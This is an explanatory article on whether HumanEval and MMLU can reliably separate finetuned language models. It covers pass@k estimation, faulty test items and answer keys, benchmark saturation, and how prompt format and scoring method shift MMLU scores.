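# How reliable are HumanEval and MMLU for comparing finetuned language models?

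## What are HumanEval and MMLU, and how are they used to compare finetuned models?

HumanEval and MMLU are public benchmarks for language models. HumanEval consists of 164 short Python programming problems. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of about 14,000 multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. A team from UC Berkeley and three other universities released MMLU in 2020, and OpenAI released HumanEval in 2021. Both tests run automatically and give a model a single percentage score, which makes them convenient for research on finetuning, where an experimenter trains an existing model further and wants to know quickly whether the result beats the original or a rival. Many of these comparisons are decided by differences of a few percentage points, and it is not obvious that either test can detect differences that small.

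### Base models and finetuning

Developers train a language model in stages. The first stage, pretraining, produces a base model by training it to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. A large model has billions of them. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may not follow instructions in that text.

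Finetuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as Python programs or answers to medical questions. In full finetuning, every weight may change, so each finetuned version has to be stored as a complete new copy of the model. One copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion weights, takes up 350 gigabytes.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation, which adjusts far fewer numbers than full finetuning. Much of a language model consists of weight matrices, tables of numbers that multiply the signals passing through each layer. LoRA freezes such a matrix, W₀, and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so that the layer computes W₀x + BAx for an input x. If W₀ is d × d, then B is d × r and A is r × d, where the rank r can be very small. In GPT-3, where d is 12,288, full finetuning of one such matrix adjusts about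 151 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 4 adjusts about 98,000.

B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the base model. A constant, α/r, scales the product BA, and changing α has roughly the same effect as changing the learning rate, the size of each training step. Once training ends, the user can add the scaled product to W₀ and run the model at its original speed. Hu and colleagues needed about 35 megabytes to store one finetuned version of GPT-3, on top of the single shared copy of the base model. LoRA can only make changes of low rank, and researchers have used HumanEval and MMLU to try to settle whether this limit reduces quality.

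Instruction tuning is finetuning on pairs of a request and a suitable response. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the request is for a news headline containing the word "computer" and the response is a headline about a computer sales deal. The term describes the data, not how the weights are updated, so instruction tuning can use either LoRA or full finetuning. An instruction-tuned model usually reads its input through a chat template, a set of fixed markers and roles around each message. Developers often publish both the base model and the instruction-tuned version. For example, *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) illustrates the process with Qwen2.5-Coder, a base model for code, and Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, its instruction-tuned version. Many experiments start from the instruction-tuned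 version and finetune it again.

### HumanEval

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) created HumanEval in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to test Codex, a family of GPT models they had finetuned on 159 gigabytes of Python files from the code-sharing site GitHub. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many published exercises. Each problem has a function signature (the function's name and inputs), a docstring (a description in English, often with examples), a reference solution and an average of 7.7 tests. The model is given only the signature and the docstring, and has to write the rest of the function. The scoring software runs the program in a sealed-off environment and counts it as correct only if it passes every test.

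Earlier work often scored programs by how closely they resembled a reference solution. This is a poor measure because two programs can look quite different and do the same thing. Chen and colleagues found that incorrect programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did.

One of the problems has this signature:

```
def longest(strings: List[str]) -> Optional[str]:
```

According to the docstring, the function must return the longest string in a list, the earliest one if there is a tie, and None if the list is empty. One program that Codex wrote, and that passed, was a single line:

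```
return max(strings, key=len) if strings else None
```

Another one failed:

```
if not strings:
    return None
strings = sorted(strings, key=len)
return strings[-1]
```

This program sorts the strings by length and returns the last one. Given the list "a", "b", "c", it returns "c", but the right answer is "a". It is correct for the empty list and for any list with a single longest string, so it would have passed a set of tests without a tie. The paper prints eight Codex programs for this problem, three of which passed.

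As those eight attempts show, a model can get a problem right on one try and wrong on the next, because there is some randomness in how it picks its words. HumanEval scores therefore take the form of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes. The simplest way to estimate it is to generate k programs per problem and see whether any of them works. Researchers before Chen and colleagues did this. The estimate is right on average, but it is noisy, since each problem contributes only a yes or a no. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number n (they used 200), count the number c that pass, and compute for each problem

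pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

before averaging over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k programs out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to pick k programs that all fail. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random handful of k contains no working program.

Suppose that 3 of 10 programs pass. For k = 1, the fraction of failures is 7/10, so pass@1 is 0.30. For k = 5, 21 of the 252 possible sets of 5 programs contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

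Chen and colleagues showed that a simpler estimate, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, where c/n is the observed pass rate, is too low on average. In the same example it gives 0.83. For instance, a model that is right half the time has a true pass@2 of 0.75. When it generates two programs, both methods give 0 if neither passes and 1 if both pass. But half the time exactly one passes. Picking both programs always includes the passing one, so the formula gives 1, while the simpler estimate gives 0.75 because it allows the failing program to be picked twice. Averaged over all outcomes, the formula gives 0.75 and the simpler estimate gives 0.625.

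Finetuning papers usually report pass@1, for which the formula reduces to c/n. Many generate only one program per problem, always taking the most probable next word (greedy decoding). The score is then the share of the 164 problems the model solved, and each problem counts for about 0.6 percentage points.

### MMLU

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU. Students collected its questions from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing exam and the Graduate Record Examination. The subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law. Every question has four options, so random guessing yields 25%. Crowdworkers without special training scored 34.5%, and the team estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, partly by educated guess. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9%, while the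 three smaller versions did no better than chance. By mid-2024, the strongest models scored around 88%.

One of MMLU's anatomy questions, shown on the dataset's page on Hugging Face (a site for sharing models and data), is "What is the embryological origin of the hyoid bone?" The options are pharyngeal arches, which are folds in the neck of an embryo: (A) the first, (B) the first and second, (C) the second, and (D) the second and third. The answer key gives D.

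In the original MMLU procedure, the prompt opens with a line naming the subject, followed by up to five solved questions from that subject (five became the usual number), and ends with the new question and the word "Answer:". The software then checks how probable the model considers A, B, C and D as the next piece of text and takes the most probable letter as the model's choice, so the model doesn't write out an answer.

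The questions come in three parts. The sizes in the paper differ slightly from those of the files that researchers actually download.

| Part | Purpose | Questions according to the paper | Questions in the released files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Solved examples for the prompt | 285 (5 per subject) | 285 |
| Validation | Choosing settings | 1,540 | 1,531 |
| Test | The reported score | 14,079 | 14,042 |

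A few dozen missing questions hardly affect a score, though they explain why papers disagree about the size of the test. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU*, an online record of question-by-question results for 150 models, lists 13,937 distinct texts among the 14,042 test questions, so some are repeats. One question is worth less than a hundredth of a point in the overall score but can be worth a full point within a subject, since the smallest subjects have only 100 test questions.

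### Two uses in finetuning research

Sometimes experimenters finetune a model to program better and use HumanEval to test whether it improved. HumanEval was created for this purpose. A GPT model with 12 billion weights solved none of the problems, Codex at the same size solved 28.8%, and a version finetuned further on correct, self-contained functions solved 37.7%.

Later papers use HumanEval for finer comparisons. *OpenCodeInstruct* (Ahmad, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) finetuned several base models on five million machine-written pairs of coding questions and solutions, and compared them with the instruction-tuned versions from the models' own makers. Its version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 78.7% on HumanEval, 15 problems more than Meta's version, which scored 69.5%. Its version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 87.8%, one problem fewer than the Qwen team's version, which scored 88.4%. The paper also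 used HumanEval to compare ways of selecting data. The Qwen model scored 82.9% after finetuning on half a million randomly chosen examples, and 83.1% after finetuning on half a million whose solutions had passed automatic tests, a difference smaller than the value of one problem. The same 164 problems are still in use. *CaliMem* (October 2026) evaluates instruction tuning for code partly on HumanEval+, which keeps the problems and adds more tests to each.

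The other use of these benchmarks is to check for forgetting. Training on one kind of task can damage abilities that the base model had, so experimenters run a broad test before and after training. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) defines forgetting as the average drop in accuracy over tasks that the training did not target, and MMLU is commonly used as one of these tasks. Luo and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, an early base model from Meta, on five writing tasks in a row, including text simplification and headline writing. Its MMLU score fell from 37.3% to 24.1%, about the level of guessing. The score of Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-7B, fell less after the same five tasks, from 39.3% to 29.9%.

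The size of such a drop depends on how it is expressed. LLaMA-7B lost 13.2 percentage points, or 34.6% by Luo and colleagues' measure, which divides the loss by the starting score and averages the result over the five stages of training. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) summarizes the whole study as a drop of about 10% on MMLU.

HumanEval can also be used to check whether finetuning has weakened a model's older abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised finetuning, in which a model imitates given answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones. They finetuned a small Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools, and tracked its older abilities with six benchmarks, including MMLU and HumanEval. Reinforcement learning left those scores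 nearly unchanged, whereas supervised finetuning lowered them substantially for similar gains on the new task. Such a conclusion requires more of a benchmark than a single score does, because it compares two drops, each of which is a difference between two scores.

### What moves a score besides ability

Both uses assume that a change in the score reflects a change in what the model can do. This assumption can fail in four ways. One is that the benchmark items may be faulty. A HumanEval problem may have tests that accept an incorrect program, and the answer key for an MMLU question may be wrong.

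Scores also depend on the prompt. With the same weights, GPT-3 scored about 37.7% on MMLU when the prompt contained no solved examples and 43.9% when it contained five. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested UnifiedQA, a model finetuned on other question-answering data, and found that removing a single end-of-text marker from its input lowered its score by several points. Finetuning can change how a model reacts to such details, so giving two models the same prompt does not necessarily make the comparison fair.

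Scores also depend on chance. A different set of 164 similar problems would have given a somewhat different score, and a second round of sampled programs might have too. Training adds more variation, because two runs that differ only in their training seed, the random number that determines things like the order of the data, produce different models.

Finally, the test questions may have been in the model's training data. Hendrycks and colleagues looked for signs that GPT-3 had memorized MMLU questions and found none, but that was in 2020, before the questions had spread. Finetuning data can also contain test questions, so Ahmad and colleagues removed instructions that shared sequences of words with their benchmarks before training on the rest. Without such a filter, a new dataset can raise a model's HumanEval score by including the answers.

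## What do the two tests measure, and how many of their questions are faulty?

Finetuning papers often report HumanEval scores as "coding" and MMLU scores as "knowledge", but each test covers only part of what its label names. Both tests also contain faulty questions, and readers need to know how many before trusting a gap of two or three points between two models' scores.

### What HumanEval covers

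*MHPP* (Dai, Lu and colleagues, 2024) sorts HumanEval's problems by what makes them difficult. It identifies seven kinds of challenge, based on the mistakes of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek Coder.

| Challenge | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Distraction | Find the relevant facts in a long description |
| Redefinition | Apply a concept or rule that the description invents |
| Shortcut | See a short solution through logic, mathematics or game theory |
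| Commonsense | Supply everyday knowledge, such as facts about time or space |
| Cornercase | Handle boundary conditions that the description leaves implicit |
| Complexity | Follow several constraints or steps |
| Codesense | Know Python's features and packages |

The remaining problems, which need only elementary string handling or arithmetic, form a group called Basic. Basic contains 29 of the test's 164 problems (17.7%), and Codesense contains 33 (20.1%). The three models rarely failed in either group, so more than a third of HumanEval does little to separate strong models, though it can still separate weak ones.

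Each HumanEval problem asks for a single function, so the test also leaves out most of what programmers do. The model never has to read several files, work with an unfamiliar library or find the bug in an existing program. It seldom has to work out what a vague request means, because the descriptions usually include examples and let it assume sensible input.

Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, show how much this last omission can matter. They gave recent models short work requests that left some edge cases unstated, such as what a function should do when its lower limit is higher than its upper limit. On 12 such tasks, GPT-5.3-codex wrote a faulty program in 50% of attempts and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 67%. On 24 HumanEval problems the rates were 8% and 3%, even with a much stricter set of tests than the original. Haeri and Ghelichi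 designed their tasks to contain hidden edge cases, so the higher rates are not estimates for everyday programming. Still, the model with fewer failures on HumanEval had more on the vague requests. (The HumanEval rates rest on only six and two failures in 72 attempts.)

Models that score higher on HumanEval tend to score higher on harder problems too. Dai and colleagues wrote 210 new problems, 30 for each of the seven challenges, and found that models ranked in a broadly similar order on these problems and on HumanEval. The gaps between models' scores changed, however. DeepSeek-V2.5 scored close to GPT-4o on HumanEval, but it solved 42.0% of the new problems, compared with 51.1% for GPT-4o.

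### What MMLU covers

Some MMLU questions, like the one about the hyoid bone, require the model to recall a fact. Others require a calculation or a chain of reasoning. The overall score averages the results on both kinds, so finetuning that improves a model's arithmetic and weakens its memory for facts might leave the score unchanged.

Many questions also depend on a place or a date. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are We Done with MMLU?* that the professional law questions assume US law without stating it. When they checked global facts questions, they had to look up almost every answer, often in statistical reports, and sometimes found conflicting sources.

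Every MMLU question also tests whether the model can handle the multiple-choice format. The clearest example is the subject Moral Scenarios. Each question describes two unrelated actions, such as wearing a fake mustache to a costume party and watering a neighbor's lawn for pay, and asks in which of them the narrator does something clearly wrong. The four options are both, only the first, only the second, or neither. The model has to judge both actions and then find the letter that matches its two judgments.

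Llama 2 with 13 billion weights does about as well as random guessing on these questions. Models do much better when they judge the same actions one at a time. Part of that improvement is expected because getting a pair right requires judging both actions correctly. Guessing succeeds half the time on a single action but only a quarter of the time on a pair, and a model that judges single actions correctly 80% of the time would get both right in only 64% of pairs if its errors were independent. Having to answer with a letter also causes errors. When allowed to state its verdicts in words, GPT-3.5 Turbo did as well on pairs as on single actions, and Vicuna-13B, a finetuned version of LLaMA, regained 63% of the accuracy it had lost on pairs. This difficulty largely disappears with GPT-4.

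The format can also reverse a ranking of finetuned models. Among models with 13 billion weights, Stable-Platypus2 scored highest on the paired questions and Firefly-Ziya-13B scored lowest, below chance. On single actions, these models all scored about the same, with Firefly-Ziya-13B slightly higher than Stable-Platypus2. An experimenter who saw only the paired questions could easily have concluded that one finetuning dataset had taught better moral judgment than the other.

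### What the scores can reveal

Despite these limits, the two tests have exposed weaknesses that human raters missed. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) finetuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on ChatGPT's answers, taken mainly from conversations users had posted online. Many developers believed this cheap method would nearly close the gap to ChatGPT. About 70 crowdworkers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

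MMLU and HumanEval scores, however, did not improve over the base model's, and adding more ChatGPT answers did not help. Accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual questions, fell from 20% to 15% for the LLaMA model with 13 billion weights. Starting from a larger base model steadily raised the scores.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the models had copied ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time, and the most heavily finetuned model 81% of the time. In one example, the finetuned model explained a machine-learning method in a confident, well-organized list in which every point was wrong. Crowdworkers without expert knowledge could easily miss such errors.

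The comparison has two weaknesses. Gudibande and colleagues removed coding prompts from the human evaluation because crowdworkers could not judge them reliably, so the raters never judged the coding ability that HumanEval tests. The finetuning data also consisted of conversations, which are quite unlike a multiple-choice exam, and the researchers suspect that this mismatch caused some of the losses. The flat scores are therefore good evidence that the models had not caught up with ChatGPT, but weaker evidence that they had learned nothing.

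The tests can also show that finetuning datasets have different strengths. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, finetuned LLaMA-13B separately on twelve instruction datasets. They measured MMLU accuracy, HumanEval pass@10, and how often GPT-4 rated each model's answers above those of an older OpenAI model. The table gives the results for the base model and five of the finetuned models.

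| Finetuning data | MMLU (%) | HumanEval pass@10 (%) | Preferred by GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.3 | 28.6 | not tested |
| Flan V2 (older language-task datasets) | 50.6 | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| ShareGPT (conversations with chatbots) | 49.3 | 34.1 | 70.5 |
| GPT4-Alpaca (responses by GPT-4) | 46.9 | 36.6 | 63.1 |
| Code-Alpaca (programming requests) | 42.5 | 34.2 | 15.8 |
| Self-Instruct (data written by GPT-3) | 30.4 | 12.5 | 5.0 |

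Flan V2 produced the best MMLU score of all twelve datasets, the third-worst HumanEval score and the lowest preference rate. Whether a paper recommended it would therefore have depended on which test the paper reported. The form of the data may partly explain these results. Researchers built Flan V2 from existing datasets for language tasks, so it may have given the model practice at exam-like questions. Its responses are also less than a tenth as long as ShareGPT's on average, which is poor preparation for writing programs.

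Many of these differences are too large for a few bad questions to explain. Scores also depend heavily on the base model. Wang and colleagues finetuned four base models, each with about 7 billion weights, on the same mixture of data. The finetuned models' MMLU scores ranged from 32.6% for OPT to 49.2% for LLaMA-2, and their HumanEval scores ranged from 8.9% to 33.9%. If two finetuned models started from different base models, a gap between their scores may have little to do with finetuning.

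### Weak tests in HumanEval

A wrong program can pass all of a problem's tests if there are only a few. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, built EvalPlus, a tool to find such programs. They showed ChatGPT each problem's reference solution and some existing test inputs, and asked it for difficult new inputs, which yielded about 30 per problem. EvalPlus then made many more by making small random changes to these, such as adding 1 to a number, repeating an item in a list or deleting part of a string.

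Some of the new inputs made no sense for the problem, such as a negative number where the function expects a positive one. For 83 of the 164 problems, Liu and colleagues therefore wrote explicit conditions that a valid input has to meet, and discarded inputs that broke them. To score a program, EvalPlus runs it and a reference solution on every remaining input and compares the results. The extended benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764.1 tests per problem. By the same count, the original has 9.6. (The average of 7.7 that Chen and colleagues gave is lower, possibly because four problems compare a program with the reference on about 100 random inputs.)

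One problem is to write a program that returns the elements two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program sorted the shared elements and then put them in a Python set, which does not preserve order. The program passed the original tests because the elements happened to come out in the right order, but it failed an added test in which both lists are 6, 8, 1.

Nearly every model scored lower on HumanEval+. The table shows the results when each model wrote one program per problem by greedy decoding.

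| Model | HumanEval (%) | HumanEval+ (%) | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 | 20 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 | 16 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2 | 64.6 | 14 |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3 | 67.1 | 7 |
| InCoder-6.7B | 15.9 | 12.2 | 6 |
| SantaCoder | 14.6 | 12.8 | 3 |

Liu and colleagues report that scores fall by up to 28.9%, but that figure is relative to the original score and is for pass@100. The largest fall in the table is 12.2 percentage points, for GPT-4.

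Some models ranked differently on HumanEval+ than on the original tests. WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama are both finetuned versions of Code Llama, Meta's model for code. On the original tests, WizardCoder tied with ChatGPT, and Phind was three problems behind both. On HumanEval+, Phind led ChatGPT by six problems and WizardCoder led ChatGPT by two. SantaCoder also overtook InCoder-6.7B, by one problem.

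The reversals in the table may be due as much to the use of a single program per problem as to the weak tests. Liu and colleagues present them as corrections to the ranking, but when they estimated pass@1 by sampling many programs for each problem, the three models kept the same order on the original and new tests. Phind was ahead of ChatGPT on both the original tests (71.6% to 69.4%) and the new ones (67.0% to 62.5%), and WizardCoder was behind ChatGPT on both.

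Liu and colleagues also found faults in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions, or 11%. Ten contained wrong logic, five mishandled an edge case and three were too slow. Problem 124 asks for a function that checks whether a date is valid. The reference solution includes this line, followed by an instruction to reject the date:

```
if month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
```

The line is meant to catch impossible days in April, June, September and November. But Python applies "and" before "or", so the condition is true whenever the day is above 30, whatever the month. The function therefore rejects December 31.

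None of the original tests uses a date that exposes this mistake, so it doesn't lower the score of a model that solves the problem correctly, but a model that makes the same mistake can also pass. Liu and colleagues had to rewrite the reference solutions before using them to judge results on new inputs.

The choice of new tests matters more than their number. Liu and colleagues selected an average of 16.1 tests per problem that still caught the wrong programs other models had written. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on this reduced set, close to its 76.2% on the full set.

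### Wrong and unclear questions in MMLU

Faults in MMLU usually work in the other direction, since a wrong answer key marks a correct answer as wrong. Gema and colleagues drew 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects, and 14 experts checked all 5,700, going back to the original source where they could find it. The experts first asked whether the question and the options were clear, then whether exactly one option was correct, and finally whether the key listed that option. This gave five types of fault:

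- **Unclear question:** one econometrics question refers to "equation 16", which does not appear in it.
- **Unclear options:** in some chemistry questions, part of the question has become option A and the original option D is missing.
- **No correct option:** the correct answer may have disappeared when someone cut five options down to four.
- **Several correct options:** one formal logic question accepts a formula and rejects an equivalent one that differs only in its brackets.
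- **Wrong key:** a correct option exists, but the key lists another.

The experts found faults in more than 9% of the sample, which Gema and colleagues named MMLU-Redux. The sample gives every subject equal weight, although some subjects have many more questions than others in the full test. Adjusting for this, they estimated that 6.49% of the full test is faulty, or about 910 of its 14,042 questions.

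The faults are unevenly spread across subjects. Virology is the worst, with faults in 57% of its questions. About a third of its questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, possibly because of mistakes in copying from a textbook. The experts also found faults in more than 20% of the questions in logical fallacies and college chemistry.

These rates depend partly on judgment. Gema and colleagues had several experts check the same questions in five subjects and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa for whether a question was faulty at all was 1.0 in formal logic but only 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality. The true rate in virology could easily be some points higher or lower, but it would still be very high.

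Removing the faulty questions changed strong models' scores a great deal in some subjects. In virology, ten leading models of 2024 scored only 55% to 60% on the original questions, mainly because of errors in the answer key, and 86% to 93% on the sound ones.

The changes in ranking are less convincing. Gema and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to first in virology, but the 16th place comes from a list of more than 50 models and the first place from a list of ten. Among those ten, Llama rose from eighth to a four-way tie for first. Only 43 virology questions in the sample were sound, so each question is worth 2.3 points, and the whole range of scores, from 86% to 93%, amounts to three questions.

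In human sexuality, the reported score of one version of GPT-4 fell from 91% to 43%. Removing faulty questions could cause such a fall only if more than four-fifths of the questions were faulty and GPT-4 had matched the answer key on nearly all the faulty ones. More likely, the two scores come from runs with different prompts or scoring.

### When faults change a comparison

Suppose that a share *e* of the questions has a wrong key, that these questions are a random selection, and that a model truly knows a share *a* of the answers. On a question with a wrong key, the model loses the point whenever it knows the answer. When it does not, it picks one of the three wrong options, and has a one-in-three chance of picking the one in the key. Its expected score is

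(1 − e)a + e(1 − a)/3

and the expected gap between two models is their true gap multiplied by 1 − 4e/3. If all of MMLU's estimated 6.49% of faulty questions had wrong keys, this factor would be 0.91, and a true gap of 5 points would shrink to about 4.6. Unclear questions do slightly less damage, because they add nothing to the gap but do not work against the better model. Random faults therefore make a real difference a little harder to see, and they do not favor either model.

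The effect is much larger in subjects with many faulty questions. In virology, a third of the answer keys are wrong and another quarter of the questions have other faults, so a true gap of 10 points between two models would shrink to about 3.

The faults in HumanEval help some models more than others. GPT-4 failed 39 problems on HumanEval+ but had passed 20 of them on the original tests. ChatGPT had passed 16 of its 60 failures, and Phind-CodeLlama 7 of its 54. GPT-4's lead over ChatGPT was therefore larger on the original tests (15.2 points) than on HumanEval+ (12.8 points). Weak tests help a model most when its wrong programs are nearly right, so a finetuning method that turns badly wrong programs into nearly right ones would raise a HumanEval score without producing more correct programs.

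Weak tests can also hide a benefit. Ahmad and colleagues gained almost nothing on HumanEval by finetuning only on solutions that had passed automatic tests. If such filtering mainly helps a model learn to handle edge cases, a benchmark that rarely checks them may not detect the improvement.

Faults can even create a score gap between equally able models if one model's finetuning data contains the same mistakes as the benchmark. A dataset collected from the same websites as MMLU's questions might repeat a wrong answer from the benchmark. A model that learned such answers to a quarter of the roughly 910 faulty questions could gain up to 1.6 points without knowing anything more. Gema and colleagues found that some models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones in professional law and formal logic, which they take as a possible sign of memorization. But a model can often guess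 the intended answer to a badly worded question without having memorized it.

### How close models are to the ceiling

Faults matter most near the top of the scale, where models have few points left to gain. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the best models score close to the highest level anyone has reached and their scores are too similar to tell them apart reliably. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the gap's standard error, the typical size of its chance error. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error.

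Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 benchmarks, and 29 had an index of at least 0.7. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated, and the paper opens with HumanEval as its example. The index is stricter than an ordinary significance test because it uses the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. It would treat MMLU's 14,042 questions as about 118.

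*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) and *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) report that frontier models now routinely score above 90% on MMLU. If 6.49% of the questions are faulty, a model that knew every answer would get the other 93.5% right, and would score about 95% if it also matched the answer key on a quarter of the faulty ones. A model scoring 92% could then gain only about 3 points by knowing more. To score much above 95%, a model would have to reproduce the mistakes in the answer key.

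HumanEval leaves even less room for improvement. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on HumanEval-X, a version of the benchmark in several programming languages. The best model scored 97.4% in Python, failing about four problems. If a user could pick the best model for each problem, the score would be 99.5%. Almost every problem can therefore be solved under its tests, and faulty problems can explain only a few of the remaining failures. Some of those may involve vague descriptions, which Liu and colleagues list as a second weakness of HumanEval. A capable model can interpret a description sensibly and still fail because the tests require a different interpretation.

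A near-perfect HumanEval score may also include wrong programs. When Haeri and Ghelichi tried five recent models on 24 of the problems, the models failed EvalPlus's tests on between 3% and 12% of their attempts. The models had to answer quickly, without extended reasoning, so they would probably fail less often at their best.

Finetuning research mostly uses smaller models, which have more room to improve. The LLaMA-13B models that Wang and colleagues finetuned all scored at or below 51% on MMLU and 37% on HumanEval, even with ten attempts per problem. Most wrong answers from such models reflect things the model cannot do. But the room to improve is shrinking. Ahmad and colleagues' version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B failed only 20 HumanEval problems, so a better method of finetuning the same base model could show its advantage only on those 20.

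## How much does an MMLU score depend on how the test is run?

MMLU supplies questions and an answer key, but researchers must choose a prompt and a rule for turning a model's output into A, B, C or D. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed one procedure, and other researchers have since used others. The choice can change a score by more than the few points that usually separate two finetuned models. Finetuning can also change which procedure suits a model.

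### Four ways to score a question

A language model reads text as tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The original MMLU procedure compares only the probabilities of A, B, C and D.

Suppose a model has just read the question about the hyoid bone, to which the answer is D, and computes these invented probabilities:

| Next token | Probability |
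|---|---|
| The | 0.55 |
| D | 0.15 |
| C | 0.12 |
| B | 0.06 |
| A | 0.04 |
| All others together | 0.08 |

D is the most probable of the four letters, so the model gets the point. But if the model had to write its answer, it would begin with "The". Software that checks only whether the response starts with the right letter would give it no point. Software that checks the whole response would give it a point only if the model went on to choose D, and it might choose C instead.

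Another method compares the probabilities of the full answers, such as "D. The second and third pharyngeal arches". The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long answers are at a disadvantage. A two-token answer with a probability of 0.5 per token has a probability of 0.25, while a six-token answer with 0.7 per token has about 0.12. Many researchers therefore divide the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens, which gives the longer answer the higher score in this example.

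A third method lets the model write a response and then extracts the chosen letter, either by searching for patterns such as "The answer is" or by having a second language model read the text. The fourth also extracts a letter, but first has the model reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting), so it can work through a calculation, which it cannot do when the software only compares letters.

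### The leaderboard discrepancy of 2023

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the evaluation software. The leaderboard used EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness, while Meta had adapted the original MMLU code. Hugging Face ran eight base models through the Harness, the original MMLU code, and HELM, Stanford's evaluation software, with five solved examples in each prompt. The table shows results for six of the models.

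| Model | Original: compares letters (%) | HELM: model writes a letter (%) | Harness, January 2023: compares full answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Falcon-40B scored 7.8 points below LLaMA-65B under the original procedure but 3.9 points above it in the Harness. Comparing full answers narrowed the range of scores. LLaMA-65B lost about 15 points, while Falcon-7B, which had scored about as well as guessing, gained almost 10. Weak models may be able to pick out some correct answers but not match them to the right letter.

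The prompts also differed slightly; the Harness, for example, left out the line naming the subject. But the original code and HELM gave similar scores even though they extract the answer differently, probably because the five examples had shown the models that a letter should come next.

Contributors to the Harness then changed it to compare letters, as the original code does, and Hugging Face began rerunning the leaderboard's models. Comparing letters is still a common way to test base models. For instance, *Write Back the Δ* (2026) used five examples, compared letters and applied no chat template.

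Published scores still differed, however. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang ran 25 models with standardized prompts and compared the results with the developers' figures. All eight proprietary models scored 1.4 to 5.0 points lower than their developers had reported. Sixteen of the 17 open models scored within 2 points of the reported figures.

Mai and Liang also criticize Google's comparison of Gemini Ultra's score of 90.0% with OpenAI's 86.4% for GPT-4. Gemini's score came from a special form of chain-of-thought prompting, while GPT-4's came from ordinary prompts with five examples. With ordinary prompts, Gemini scored 83.7%.

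### Option order, labels and spaces

Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, ran 11 models on MMLU under more than 20 variations to test how much small changes of format can alter a ranking. Some models moved by as many as eight places when the team replaced the answer letters with rare symbols, always put the right answer in the same position, or scored each answer without showing the model the other options.

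The ranking stayed almost the same when the team removed the subject from the prompt, replaced "Answer:" with "Correct Answer:", or used solved examples from the wrong subject.

The effect of position especially complicates comparisons between a base model and its finetuned version. The table shows accuracy for Llama 2 7B and for the chat model Meta made from it, both tested without solved examples.

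| Position of the right answer | Base model (%) | Chat model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original test | 41.8 | 46.4 |
| Always A | 66.4 | 30.8 |
| Always B | 30.4 | 69.4 |
| Always C | 36.3 | 50.1 |
| Always D | 23.4 | 28.2 |

The base model tends to choose A and the chat model tends to choose B, so the chat model is 39 points ahead when the correct answer is always B and about 36 points behind when it is always A. The original test spreads the correct answers over all four positions, so these biases partly cancel out. The chat model leads by 4.6 points there and by 5.5 points on average across the four versions with a fixed answer position, so its advantage is probably real.

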